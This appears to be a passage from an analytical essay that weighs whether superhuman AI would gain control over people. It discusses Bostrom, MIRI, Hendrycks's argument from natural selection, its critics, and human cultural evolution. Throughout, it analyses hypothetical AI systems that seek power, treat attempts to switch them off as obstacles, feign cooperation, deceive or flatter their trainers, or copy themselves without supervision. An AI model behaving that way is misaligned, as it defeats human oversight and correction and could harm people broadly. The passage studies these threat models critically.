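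MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills. Such a system could be far better than people at mathematics and programming but still poor at something it would need to take power. MIRI's definition of superintelligence excludes such a system, so MIRI has to show that progress would continue until no important weakness remained.

MIRI's other main argument supports Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis by explaining why a capable machine would seek power. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to foresee obstacles, change its plans and keep going. The chess program Stockfish already does this within a game. If its opponent blocks one plan to win, it finds another. A machine that worked this way in the wider world could treat people who tried to switch it off or change its goals as further obstacles.

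If that account is right, it gives a reason to expect conflict between people and machines but does not show who would win. Stockfish beats every human at chess but has no power over them outside the game. MIRI uses Stockfish to show that a system can pursue a goal persistently without being superintelligent. MIRI's confidence about who would win therefore depends on the broad range of abilities it includes in its definition of superintelligence.

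### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that people could lose control of the future without any machine planning a takeover. He argues that companies and armed forces will compete by handing more and more work to AI, and that those that refuse will fall behind. The competitors will copy the systems that do best and abandon the rest. Over many rounds, in his view, AI systems will come to have whatever traits help them spread, including deceptiveness, a tendency to seek power, and an ability to make themselves hard to switch off.

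Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, such as their code or design, at the expense of others. They need not have selfish motives. He compares this to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no malice, but flukes that behave this way leave more descendants.

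To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, he uses three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ in their traits. AI systems will differ in their goals, their planning ability and their models of the world, partly because users will adapt them to different jobs.
2. *Retention.* Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build new AIs by modifying old ones, or by reusing their designs and training data, and AIs can also imitate one another.
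3. *Differential fitness.* Some variants spread faster than others. Users will adopt AIs that are more accurate, cheaper or more adaptable, and will drop the others.

None of the conditions mentions genes or living things. Hendrycks makes the same point with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

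Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The second term covers differences between individuals and their successors. If *z* were an AI system's willingness to bend rules, and companies made more copies of systems that bent them, the first term would push the average up.

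Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its AI never to break the law and a less responsible one that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options. It may seldom use them, but when it can profit from an undetected crime it will do better than its rival, and other companies will have a reason to copy it. Even if some developers build safe systems, others can build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. Hendrycks thinks these changes could be very fast, because a population of AIs might go through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime.

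The objection that intelligence is overrated is weaker against Hendrycks's argument than against Bostrom's. Critics say that species also succeed through fast reproduction, hardiness and cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that machines would have these advantages too. Like Bostrom, he says that AIs could copy themselves perfectly, and he adds that an AI could keep backups of itself. Most people can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AIs might maintain thousands or even millions with one another. Even if traits like these explain why species succeed, machines could have most of them.

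But spreading is different from gaining control. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. Cattle and pigs have reproduced very successfully, yet farmers decide when nearly all of them die. AI systems could likewise spread everywhere and still do what people wanted. To get from spreading to control, Hendrycks returns to the comparison with gorillas and argues that a highly intelligent selfish AI could foresee and defeat attempts to contain it. Here he relies on the same link between intelligence and power as Bostrom.

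*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with more emphasis on dependence. It warns that AIs could become embedded in society and expand their influence in ways people could not reverse. If people came to depend on AIs in this way, the AIs might gain some control without having to outwit anyone.

### Boudry and Friederich on domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfish machines likely, because animal breeding meets the conditions too. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient. An aggressive dog may be put down for biting someone, or its owner may prevent it from breeding. Blind selection produces ruthless creatures, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what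 they want.

The Price equation allows for either outcome. Its first term is positive whenever individuals with more of a trait leave more successors, whether the cause is a harsh winter or a dog breeder's preferences. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only when no one directs the selection.

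Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI met this test at the time of writing. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do. They can replace a whole design at once or borrow from a competitor, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents and evolve mainly through small variations. Boudry and Friederich do not use "domesticated" to mean safe, since an army might breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

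Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argues that competition constrains the people who do the selecting. A company that chooses a less safe AI to keep up with its rivals has made the choice that competition favours, whatever its managers would have preferred. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use.

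### Domestication in a competitive market

Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is far safer than it used to be, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer and now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

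These cases show that competition need not favour danger, but that much depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Airline passengers are on the plane when it crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A company that uses AI to manipulate its customers or evade the law can keep the profits while other people bear the harm. It would select against an AI that cheated its owner, but perhaps not against one that cheated everyone else. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on the right pressures, such as consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability laws, as they acknowledge.

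They also acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two ways. AI has so many uses that regulators may be unable to list all the ways it could fail, and engineers understand much less about how it works. They do not think either difference would make selection blind. A technology with many uses will face many kinds of tests and rules. And farmers successfully bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, although they sometimes produced poisonous plants by mistake.

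Breeders' ignorance of inner workings may do more harm in AI than it did in farming. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters" while nature can act on the whole machinery of life. AI breeders, likewise, can reward only the behaviour they observe. Hendrycks points out that training meant to reward a system for telling the truth actually rewards it for saying what its trainers believe. A flattering system could therefore spread faster than an honest one even if everyone involved was trying to breed honesty.

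On deception, Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hid its selfishness to survive selection would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from its designers. This is a good reply to the case of a scheming AI, but it is less effective against that of a flattering AI, which needs no hidden aim and may behave in ways its users like. Flattery is very different from a drive to dominate, however, and Hendrycks does not show that selection for pleasing behaviour would lead to one.

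His broad use of "selfish" makes this gap harder to see. He counts an AI as selfish if it puts someone out of work by automating their job, or if it makes other AIs harder to understand. Competition could easily favour such systems because they are useful to their buyers, and they might gradually reduce human influence over the economy. But that gives no reason to expect them to resist their owners the way a wild animal resists capture.

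Consumers do not choose weapons, but Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, that even hostile governments want AI that obeys them. A state may want robots that kill its enemies, but not robots that turn on their makers. This is a strong point about what states would select for on purpose. Obedient weapons could still do terrible harm, but the people who commanded them would hold the power. Haste is a bigger problem for Boudry's argument because, as he accepts, rivals in a race may release products they have not tested properly.

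Reading Hendrycks did change Boudry's mind on one point. He and Friederich agree that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral", meaning that systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power. They suggest this could happen through human error or because somebody deliberately set up such a contest. Even then, they doubt that blind selection would last long among highly intelligent machines, which could plan their own improvement instead. If nobody released the machines, they would have to escape human control on their own, and whether they could depends again on how much power their abilities would give them.

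## The case that success depends on many traits besides intelligence

### Brains that grew without bringing power

Bostrom's main evidence that intelligence brings power is the power humans gained after a fairly small change in the brains of apes. In his 2014 review, Davis pointed out that animal brains had already grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did between ape and human, yet this larger increase "had no such effect" on power. On Davis's reading, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people as people are to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead to people as an elephant is to a mouse. The elephant has a vastly larger brain but no means of controlling mice.

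Carlsmith's remark about chimpanzees and mice relies on the same pattern, but Davis's version covers the whole evolutionary record. Only one of the increases in brain size that evolution has produced came with control over other species. Defenders can again reply that control begins only above a threshold.

Davis's argument also has a gap, because he draws a conclusion about intelligence from measurements of brains. Elsewhere in the review he says that nobody knows how brains and intelligence are related across animals, since nobody has a useful measure of animal intelligence or even a definition. If so, an elephant may not be much more intelligent than a mouse, and its lack of power over mice is little evidence of what greater intelligence would do. This uncertainty weakens Bostrom's case too, since he reasons from the size and organisation of brains.

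Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's reply to Davis, thinks the gap between elephants and mice is a poor guide to machines. He says the advantages on Bostrom's list would produce far larger gaps, and that speed alone would be enough. Davis had given speed little weight, arguing that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can if somebody is willing to wait ten times as long. Bensinger answers that saving time is exactly the sort of advantage that worries Bostrom. He imagines a small community of AI scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. By his figures, they could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

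His arithmetic is almost exact. An average year has 8,766 hours, so a million hours is about 114 years, and a million days is about 2,740 years. These are years of thought without sleep or weekends, so they understate how long a human would need to do the same work. A scientist who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to work a million hours.

But the calculation measures thinking time, which Bensinger calls progress. In a footnote he concedes that a breakthrough might first require a huge particle accelerator, and that the resources to build it might then matter more than the speed of thought. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes this a general objection in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard.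 Someone has to run experiments, and many take months or years because a cell's metabolism cannot go any faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, and researchers must then check them against the real process at its own pace.

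After one hour, Bensinger's scientists would have had a century to think, but no experiment that takes longer than an hour would have finished. How much this would hold them back depends on the field. Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, where natural processes are slow or the equipment is enormous. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a programmer can test most software in seconds. Kelly's objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a superintelligence would quickly invent revolutionary weapons, but a weak reason to doubt that it would quickly become a superb hacker or improve its own code. He accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, partly by generating questions that no human would ask.

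Bensinger also draws a comparison with a person who travels a thousand years into the past with whatever modern knowledge and technology they want. Such a person could conceivably become dominant. But the traveller would bring equipment made by modern industry and the results of centuries of experiments, whereas a fast mind would only have had the equivalent of centuries to think.

Bensinger's best reply to Davis is that evolution would struggle to produce most of the advantages on Bostrom's list, so their absence from nature is no evidence against them. No mammal can copy its brain or move it to faster hardware, so we can learn little about machines from elephants, but the same is true of gorillas. If machine intelligence would differ from ours in ways that have no parallel among animals, the animal record cannot show whether it would be weak or powerful. Bensinger's reply preserves Bostrom's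 conclusion but gives up much of the support that the comparison with apes was supposed to provide.

Davis accepts that the gap in intelligence between Einstein and an average person is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. But he denies that engineers would therefore cross it quickly because, he argues, they understand even less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the kinds of thinking everyone shares. Bensinger replies that if one generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, deliberate design should be able to do much more. His reply gives a reason to expect very intelligent machines, but it doesn't show how powerful they would be.

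Another reason Davis doubts that intelligence would decide the matter is that people will build the machines. He says engineers could hide a device inside a robot that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal, and the robot could not prevent this. Bensinger says that off switches will not be enough unless researchers also solve the problem of keeping a self-modifying AI stable and open to correction. People would also need to know when to use the switch, and the AI in Bostrom's scenario pretends to be cooperative until it is too late. Davis accepts that something can always go wrong, and says he would not object to restrictions that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence.

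### Extinction without intelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people who fear this often assume that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no case of this apart from extinctions caused by humans, but they do know of cases in which less intelligent species helped wipe out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 375 to 360 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

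The example shows that one group of organisms can destroy another without being more intelligent, which Bostrom never denied. He claims that intelligence gave humans their position, and other traits could still lead to other kinds of success. The plants, like bacteria that kill people, had no choice in what they did. The example is not reassuring either, since the plants' lack of brains did not make the Devonian animals any safer.

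According to Richards and colleagues, one species causes the extinction of another by competing for the same resources, by hunting or consuming it, or by altering the climate or habitat it depends on. The first and third routes are close to what Bostrom describes, because his superintelligence would compete for the land and energy that people use, and its construction projects may destroy the places where they live. They argue that none of the three applies to current AI, chiefly because it depends on people for its power, chips and repairs. This argument is much stronger than the one about plants, because the dependence would protect people even from a machine far more intelligent than they are, for as long as it lasted.

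They also object to the picture of species as a ladder, or "Great Chain of Being", in which the cleverer rule the less clever. In their view, species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and natural selection often favours cooperation between them. They expect AI and humans to develop such a partnership. But two species can depend on each other while only one controls the relationship. Beekeepers need bees, for example, but the beekeepers decide where the hives go. A web of mutual dependence can therefore include very unequal relationships, and Bostrom's argument only requires the one between AI and humans to be like that.

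### A trait that endangers its bearer

Klotz (2026) makes a much longer argument from evolution in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, which asks how valuable general intelligence is for survival. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything resembling general intelligence. Klotz also argues that mass extinctions have not favoured cleverer animals. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts because he thinks people otherwise choose measures that flatter them, such as technology or control of the environment. He suggests that a cheetah that could reason about evolution might conclude that speed was the most valuable trait a species could have.

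Klotz then argues that intelligence may be harmful in the long run. As far as he can tell, it is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that uses it, which he calls the "existential risk paradox". Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. They can now also engineer pandemics and change the climate. Klotz argues that any animal that understands its surroundings well enough to transform them will also be able to transform them in ways it cannot fully predict or control. He suggests, more speculatively, that astronomers may have found no sign of other civilisations because those civilisations destroyed themselves.

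Klotz considers the reply that intelligence can also prevent extinction, since people might one day deflect an asteroid, which horseshoe crabs will never do. He calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but answers that no intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that humans have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to deal with them.

He also admits that his comparison suffers from survivorship bias, because it compares humans with lineages that happen to have lasted. This bias weakens the paradox more than he allows. A species that ate all its food and died out would not appear on a list of long-lived lineages, so the list cannot show that only intelligent species endanger themselves. At most, humans may be the only species able to do it so quickly and in so many ways.

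Even if Klotz is right about all of this, he has not shown that intelligence gives little power. He says that general intelligence "*does* confer extraordinary instrumental power", and his paradox requires it, because only a very powerful species could kill itself with nuclear weapons. The cheetah's speed gives it no control over what happens to blue whales, whereas people hunted the whales almost to extinction and then largely stopped. Klotz disputes Bostrom's first premise only if "dominate" means "last a long time", but Bostrom uses it to mean control.

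Klotz's argument makes Bostrom's conclusion about control more alarming. Bostrom worries mostly about a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Klotz thinks even a machine with good goals would be dangerous, because it too could change the world in ways it failed to foresee. He also thinks a machine might develop the means of catastrophe much faster than humans did. If he is right, a machine civilisation might not last long, but people would still have to live through its mistakes.

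### Many dimensions and the cost of breadth

Kelly rejects an assumption behind the arguments so far, that it makes sense to call one species more intelligent than another. He says nobody could rank animals as different as an octopus, a horse and a parrot by intelligence, because zoologists have no single measure that covers the many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects AI to develop into hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of which will exceed human thinking in some respects but none in every respect.

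He compares them with industrial machines. After two hundred years of engineering, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the person does.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that comparisons of intelligence can be meaningful even though intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the writer because they are far better at each skill. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way. It "only needs to outperform us", which does not require a humanlike or unlimited mind.

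This argument refutes the claim that the comparison has no meaning. It doesn't show that a machine will ever be ahead on every dimension, and according to the post, machines will probably overtake people gradually, in one respect after another. A commenter added that coaches know which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a machine had pulled ahead on every dimension or only on the ones people had thought to test.

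Another defence is that the dimensions of intelligence tend to go together. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence with strength. "Strength" covers many abilities, but they usually go together, so it makes sense to say that a boxer is stronger than somebody's grandmother. The strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. According to the post, GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on both parts, and larger AI models with more training data generally improve at many tasks together.

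The evidence about AI models matters most here, because people's abilities go together partly for reasons, such as good health and schooling, that need not apply to machines. A machine that improved at everything together would leave people few areas in which to stay ahead. But both SAT scores come from written tests, and the correlation between them doesn't show whether a machine that excels at such tests will also be good at holding a political coalition together.

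Kelly also argues that a mind, like a Swiss army knife, can do many jobs only by doing none of them very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops this point in an essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that he first published in July 2017. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These imply that any search algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest, so that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

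MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to a similar use of these theorems by Chollet, an AI researcher. The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, including problems from universes where the past is no guide to the future. In our universe the past usually is a guide, so a method that learns from experience can do well on a huge range of problems and badly only on ones that never arise.

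The reply illustrates this with coins. Suppose that a coin has an unknown bias and has so far landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times. A rule that goes back to Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about two in three.

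Laplace's rule is more general than a specialist rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. If a coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, the specialist rule is right from the first toss, and Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred tosses to catch up. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the specialist rule stays wrong, while Laplace's rule adjusts to the new bias just as easily. The general rule's only disadvantage here is a slow start. People are more general still, because they notice patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. MIRI makes the same point with animals. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it.

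Hoel anticipates this answer. He agrees that the theorems cover a much wider range of problems than the real world presents, but says he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he believes holds for evolution, engineering and intelligence alike. To show why, he imagines a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than any creature now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No one could build such a creature, and Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

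Hoel's comparison sets too high a standard, because his superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality, while a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to beat only humans, who are generalists. One of Hoel's readers made the related point that a designer must trade one ability against another only when a mind is already as good as its resources permit, and that human minds may be far from that limit.

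Part of Hoel's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 he could point out that one AI flew the plane while another filtered spam, and that no single network could play Go, tell a funny story and bluff at poker. In a later note he accepts that individual agents now do well across many tasks, and he expects to see AI roughly as general as human intelligence in his lifetime. He still doubts that it will have the almost magical powers that Bostrom and others attribute to superintelligence.

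Hoel's prediction that specialists will outcompete any generalist may be right about jobs but wrong about power. Orcas swim better than people, but people can capture orcas and keep them in tanks. A generalist can also use specialists. Kelly points out that no one machine does everything better than a person, but somebody who commanded all the machines would have the strengths of each. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to be a single all-purpose mind, so a system that directed many narrow machines could qualify. Kelly and Hoel give good reasons to expect that machines will be better at some things than others, but not to expect that this will always favour people.

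### Where "intelligence" already means power

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor rates how plausible four of Bostrom's claims are under each of the three meanings of "intelligence" he finds in Bostrom's book. He calls these ratings vague and subjective.

| Claim | Ability at most or all human mental tasks | A single measurable quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
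| AI would improve quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It would gain all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It could have absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It would not change its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Only the second row is directly about power, and the three meanings differ most there. Under the first meaning, a superintelligence has the superpowers by definition, so the only uncertainty is whether anyone can build one. Under the other two, the claim that it would have them needs evidence.

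A defender of the argument need not accept Fodor's demand that "intelligence" keep one meaning throughout. Carlsmith avoids the demand by dropping the word and listing abilities that bring power. But anyone who keeps the word can easily slide from one meaning to another, as Bensinger does in his reply to Davis. He says the claim that more intelligence necessarily brings correspondingly more power is too strong, or else trivial if "intelligence" names a kind of power. A few lines later, he calls "intelligence" as good a name as any for the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or a particular environment. In that sense, intelligent machines would be powerful by definition, and the human record could not count as evidence for the claim.

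Even a definition in terms of success leaves more open than it seems to. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a well-known one in 2007, which Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment and V is how well the agent does in that environment. Each environment has a weight *w*, which is larger for simpler environments, and the agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted results. An agent with a high total succeeds in many settings, so power seems to be part of the definition.

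But a high total can hide a weakness in one environment. Hoel observes that people would score poorly on this measure, because humans are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. Suppose there were only two environments, a set of such puzzles with a weight of 0.9 and a struggle for power against an opponent with a weight of 0.1. A machine that scored 1 on the puzzles and 0.1 in the struggle would total 0.91, while humans who scored 0.2 and 0.9 would total 0.27. The machine would be more than three times as intelligent by this measure, but it would lose the struggle. For intelligence to guarantee power, the definition would have to count success against human opposition, and then it would assume what Bostrom needs to prove.

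Oldenburg and colleagues trace disputes of this kind to two views of intelligence. Realists believe in one general capacity that all minds have to some degree. Pluralists, who would include Kelly and Hoel, believe in many capacities that make sense only in their own settings. When larger AI models improve at many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see systems that have become better at those tests.

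Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every way of thinking that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, as on the pluralist view, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. Other properties then become more useful, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. Even if Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" means nothing, that would not make anyone safer, because a machine might still be able to overpower people.

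### Intelligence as one ingredient among several

The Devonian plants and horseshoe crabs show that organisms can kill or last without intelligence, but not that intelligence brings little control. The best version of the objection leaves them out and starts from Davis's observation that brains grew for a very long time without bringing control over other species. The animal that eventually gained control also had hands, language, a large society and the ability to learn from what others had tried. Intelligence may have been essential and still have made little difference until those other traits were present. A machine might have far more intelligence than humans and remain weak because it lacked some other trait.

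Whether that would happen depends on how intelligence combines with other sources of power. Suppose that power is the product of intelligence and resources, P = I × R, where resources include bodies, allies, equipment and tested knowledge. A machine with a million times as much intelligence as its opponents could then have a hundred-thousandth of their resources and still be ten times as powerful. Suppose instead that power is limited by whichever of the two is scarcer, so that P = min(I, R). Once the machine had more intelligence than its resources could support, further intelligence would not add to its power. Both formulas are far too simple, but they show that the critic has to establish that intelligence is a poor substitute for other traits as well as that those traits matter, since they matter in the first formula too.

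Kelly's physicists without a collider illustrate the second formula. A computer virus that spreads around the world from one laptop seems closer to the first, because a little clever code makes up for having almost no equipment. Real contests for power probably involve both, so the objection can apply to fusion research but not to hacking.

Bostrom has a reply even where the second formula holds. A machine that is short of resources can use its intelligence to get more, for example by earning money or persuading people to help. Humans did something similar, starting without farms or laboratories, but it took them an extremely long time. By Klotz's dates, about 290,000 of our species' 300,000 years had passed before anyone farmed, and as late as 70,000 years ago there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people on Earth. Some mental change may explain the symbols and elaborate tools that appear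 around 77,000 years ago, but farming began more than 60,000 years after that. The first farmers belonged to the same species as the people who had lived without farming, and so do the eight billion people alive today.

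## The case that shared culture made humans dominant

If human brains have changed little since farming began, something else must explain most of the power people have gained since. Many anthropologists think it is *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and skills that each generation learns from earlier ones and adds to. They agree with Bostrom that humans dominate other species, but they think individual intelligence explains much less of this dominance than he does. Bostrom also mentions culture, but he treats it as a result of greater intelligence.

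The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this case in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to *Book Review*, a blogger's account of the book, Henrich denies that our ancestors became exceptional by crossing some threshold of IQ. He thinks even educated modern people could not work out how to make fire or stone tools by intelligence alone. In his view, the turning point came when people began to pass practices to each other and to later generations, so that selection could act on know-how and social norms as well as on genes. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, an online essay that takes a similar view, describes culture as a search that many brains conduct in parallel and that continues after any of them dies. It credits this search with the discovery of fire, symbolic communication, and the division of labour.

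### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew and three years' supply of food. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call it the best-equipped British polar expedition up to that time. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All 129 of them died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. Their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

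Finding that fat took skills the sailors did not have. In winter the local Inuit, the Netsilik, hunted at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a tuft of down over the opening moved. To hunt caribou, the Inuit needed powerful bows but had only driftwood, horn and antler to make them from. They made the bows short and wide, with tips that curved forward, and lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop them breaking.

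The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, beginning in 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His expedition survived and became the first to sail the entire Northwest Passage. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other stranded explorers who could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had done all this for centuries.

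Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so a difference in intelligence does not explain why the sailors starved and the Netsilik did not. Group size may have contributed, since the Netsilik lived in small groups while Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed. The sailors may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. But Amundsen's success suggests that local knowledge made much of the difference.

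More importantly for Bostrom's argument, the comparison holds intelligence constant and varies only knowledge, so it cannot measure how much intelligence contributed to the human lead over other animals. A chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka. The same limit applies to Carlsmith's remark that a lone human without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee, because only the human could have used the education.

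Boyd and colleagues also describe populations that lost useful skills. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Without these tools, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou or efficiently catch the plentiful fish in the streams. They remembered the missing tools but could not recreate them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow.

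A more famous example is Tasmania, where the tool kit became simpler after the sea cut the island off from Australia. Henrich has argued that the island had too few people to maintain difficult skills. Other anthropologists dispute this, because the Tasmanians may have chosen to abandon tools that were no longer worth making as the climate and their food sources changed. Archaeologists would find fewer kinds of tools in either case. The evidence from Greenland is better because the Polar Inuit took up the lost tools as soon as somebody showed them how.

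### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a different explanation of human success in 2010, building on work by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. He argued that humans occupy a "cognitive niche" because they can reason about cause and effect wherever they are, while other animals have mental abilities suited to particular environments. People build mental models of their surroundings and use them to devise traps, weapons and poisons, which they test and improve within their own lifetimes. Language and social learning help by spreading the results.

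Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. They doubt that this is enough to explain how people came to live in almost every habitat on land, and they propose a "cultural niche" instead. Their theory and Pinker's both include intelligence and learning from others. On Pinker's account, somebody works out a solution and other people then learn it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues think culture can also produce solutions that nobody worked out and that many of their users do not understand.

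Their argument begins with a surprising result, that imitation can spread without leaving the average person any better off. Suppose that knowing how to live in a place is worth 10 units to a forager, and that working it out alone takes effort equal to 4 units. A forager who learns alone gains 6. The first imitators gain nearly 10, because copying takes almost no effort. But as imitators multiply, more of them copy other imitators, whose information may be out of date or come from somewhere else. Imitation keeps spreading until the copied information is right only 60 per cent of the time, at which point imitators also gain an average of 6.

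So the ease of copying cannot by itself explain why culture made people successful. Boyd and colleagues argue that copying must also help the population find better solutions. This can happen if people rely on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. It can also happen if each generation starts from the best existing design and makes small improvements, which are easier to find than large ones. And people who copy both the most successful hunter in one village and the best bow-maker in another may make a better bow than either of them, even if they don't know which features matter.

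They give the example of the Greenland kayak. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his by trailing a line behind it, but this failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but this did not work very well either. Younger hunters copied him but made poor rudders, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position, the plates happened to keep the kayaks steady enough for shooting. Small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern design.

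This story arguably supports Pinker in part, since Reimer reasoned about causes and tested his ideas. Other examples fit the cultural niche better. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which reduces poisoning, but they give quite different explanations for doing so. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even the demonstrator's unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. Copying everything wastes some effort on the box, but it also means children can learn practices whose purpose nobody can explain.

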